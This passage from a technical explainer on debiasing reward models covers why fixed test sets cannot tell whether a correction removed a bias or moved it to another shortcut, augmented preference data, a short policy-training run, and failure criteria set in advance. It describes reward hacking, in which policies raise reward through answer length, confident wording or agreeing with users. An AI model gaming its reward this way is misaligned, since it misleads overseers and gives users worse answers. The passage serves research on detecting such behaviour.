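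Lamparth and colleagues construct four cases that differ only in the starting policy. The test answers, their true quality, and their reward scores before and after the correction are the same. In the first case, the trained policy improves and no other shortcut grows. In the second, it improves but another shortcut grows. In the third, another shortcut grows and the policy doesn't improve. In the fourth, the policy gets worse and no other shortcut changes. Every score calculated from the test set is identical in all four cases, so these scores can't show which case occurred, even if the test set has more fixed answers or more categories.

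They also prove that measuring the policy's answers before and after the correction is enough to tell the cases apart, if the measurements cover true quality and every relevant shortcut. In practice, a team can rule out only the shortcuts it has thought to measure. The proof shows that fixed tests can fail, but not how often. The correlations of 0.61 and 0.75 in Wen and colleagues' experiment suggest that fixed tests are still informative.

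Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published methods for reducing bias and found none with enough evidence to show that it had removed the bias rather than shifted it to another shortcut. For five methods, the true quality of the answers fell in at least one setting, although for two of these the drop emerged only when Lamparth and colleagues retested them. Another 12 reported better policies but didn't track a specified set of other shortcuts. The remaining 13 didn't measure whether the policy had improved. Many of these methods may still work well.

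### From a length penalty to augmented data

Retraining a reward model on new pairs is different from subtracting a penalty. For methods that change the preference data for DPO, Lamparth and colleagues prove that measuring the policy is still enough to classify the outcome. They expect the negative result to carry over too, but they don't prove it. The main reason to expect this is that the test answers still differ from the ones the policy will write, whatever method produced the reward model.

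The fall from 0.56 to 0.41 is a poor forecast of how much harm augmented data might do. A length penalty lowers a long answer's score even when the length is useful. A tie pair only trains the reward model to ignore length, and a counterfactual pair can also increase the reward for correct answers.

Some augmented data resembles a penalty, though. *RewardExplainer* keeps the chosen answer and adds a suspected shortcut, such as a superficial stylistic habit, to the rejected one. The answer with the added habit always loses, so the reward model may learn to penalize the habit instead of ignoring it. *RewardExplainer* evaluates the retrained models on fixed benchmarks, which can't show what a policy would do to avoid the habit. In the illustration, the 400 ties counter a preference for length, but none of the data was designed to make confident wording neutral. If confident wording correlates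 with quality in the training pairs, the reward model could rely on it more once length stops helping.

### A short policy run

In the final test, the team trains a policy with each reward model. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small model for 600 steps, which is feasible on a single GPU. The team uses two starting policies from different model families, because a reward model that suits one may not suit the other. It trains each combination of reward model and starting policy four times, because results can vary a lot between runs.

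The team compares policies that have moved equally far from their starting point, as measured by KL divergence. Using the same β for both reward models could let one policy move further than the other, because label noise may have shrunk one model's score gaps more. The augmented model might then look safer only because its policy had moved less.

Before and after training, the team measures how often the policy corrects false premises, how often it wrongly contradicts true ones, and how it handles borderline ones. It also measures stated confidence, agreement with the user's mistaken beliefs, accuracy on unrelated factual questions, and answer length, which it should track throughout the run. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to increase reward by making answers longer, while lengths were much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter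 one. People should check a sample of the answers, because the judge that labelled the training data may share the reward model's biases.

### Results that should rule out the augmented model

The team should decide what counts as failure before it sees any results. It should keep the baseline, or go back to the data, if any of the following happens:

- The gain on the sealed set disappears on pairs by outside writers, or a larger set of borderline pairs shows a loss.
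- The augmented model does worse than the baseline when the wrong answer is longer or better formatted, even if its average accuracy is higher.
- It favours one language model's answers over better answers from another.
- Its best-of-N picks get worse as N rises from 16 to 64 while their scores keep rising.
- The trained policy contradicts more users who are right. This would be disqualifying even if it also corrected more false premises, because a policy can do both by disagreeing with everyone.
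- The policy becomes more confident without becoming more accurate, or gets more unrelated facts wrong than the policy trained with the baseline.
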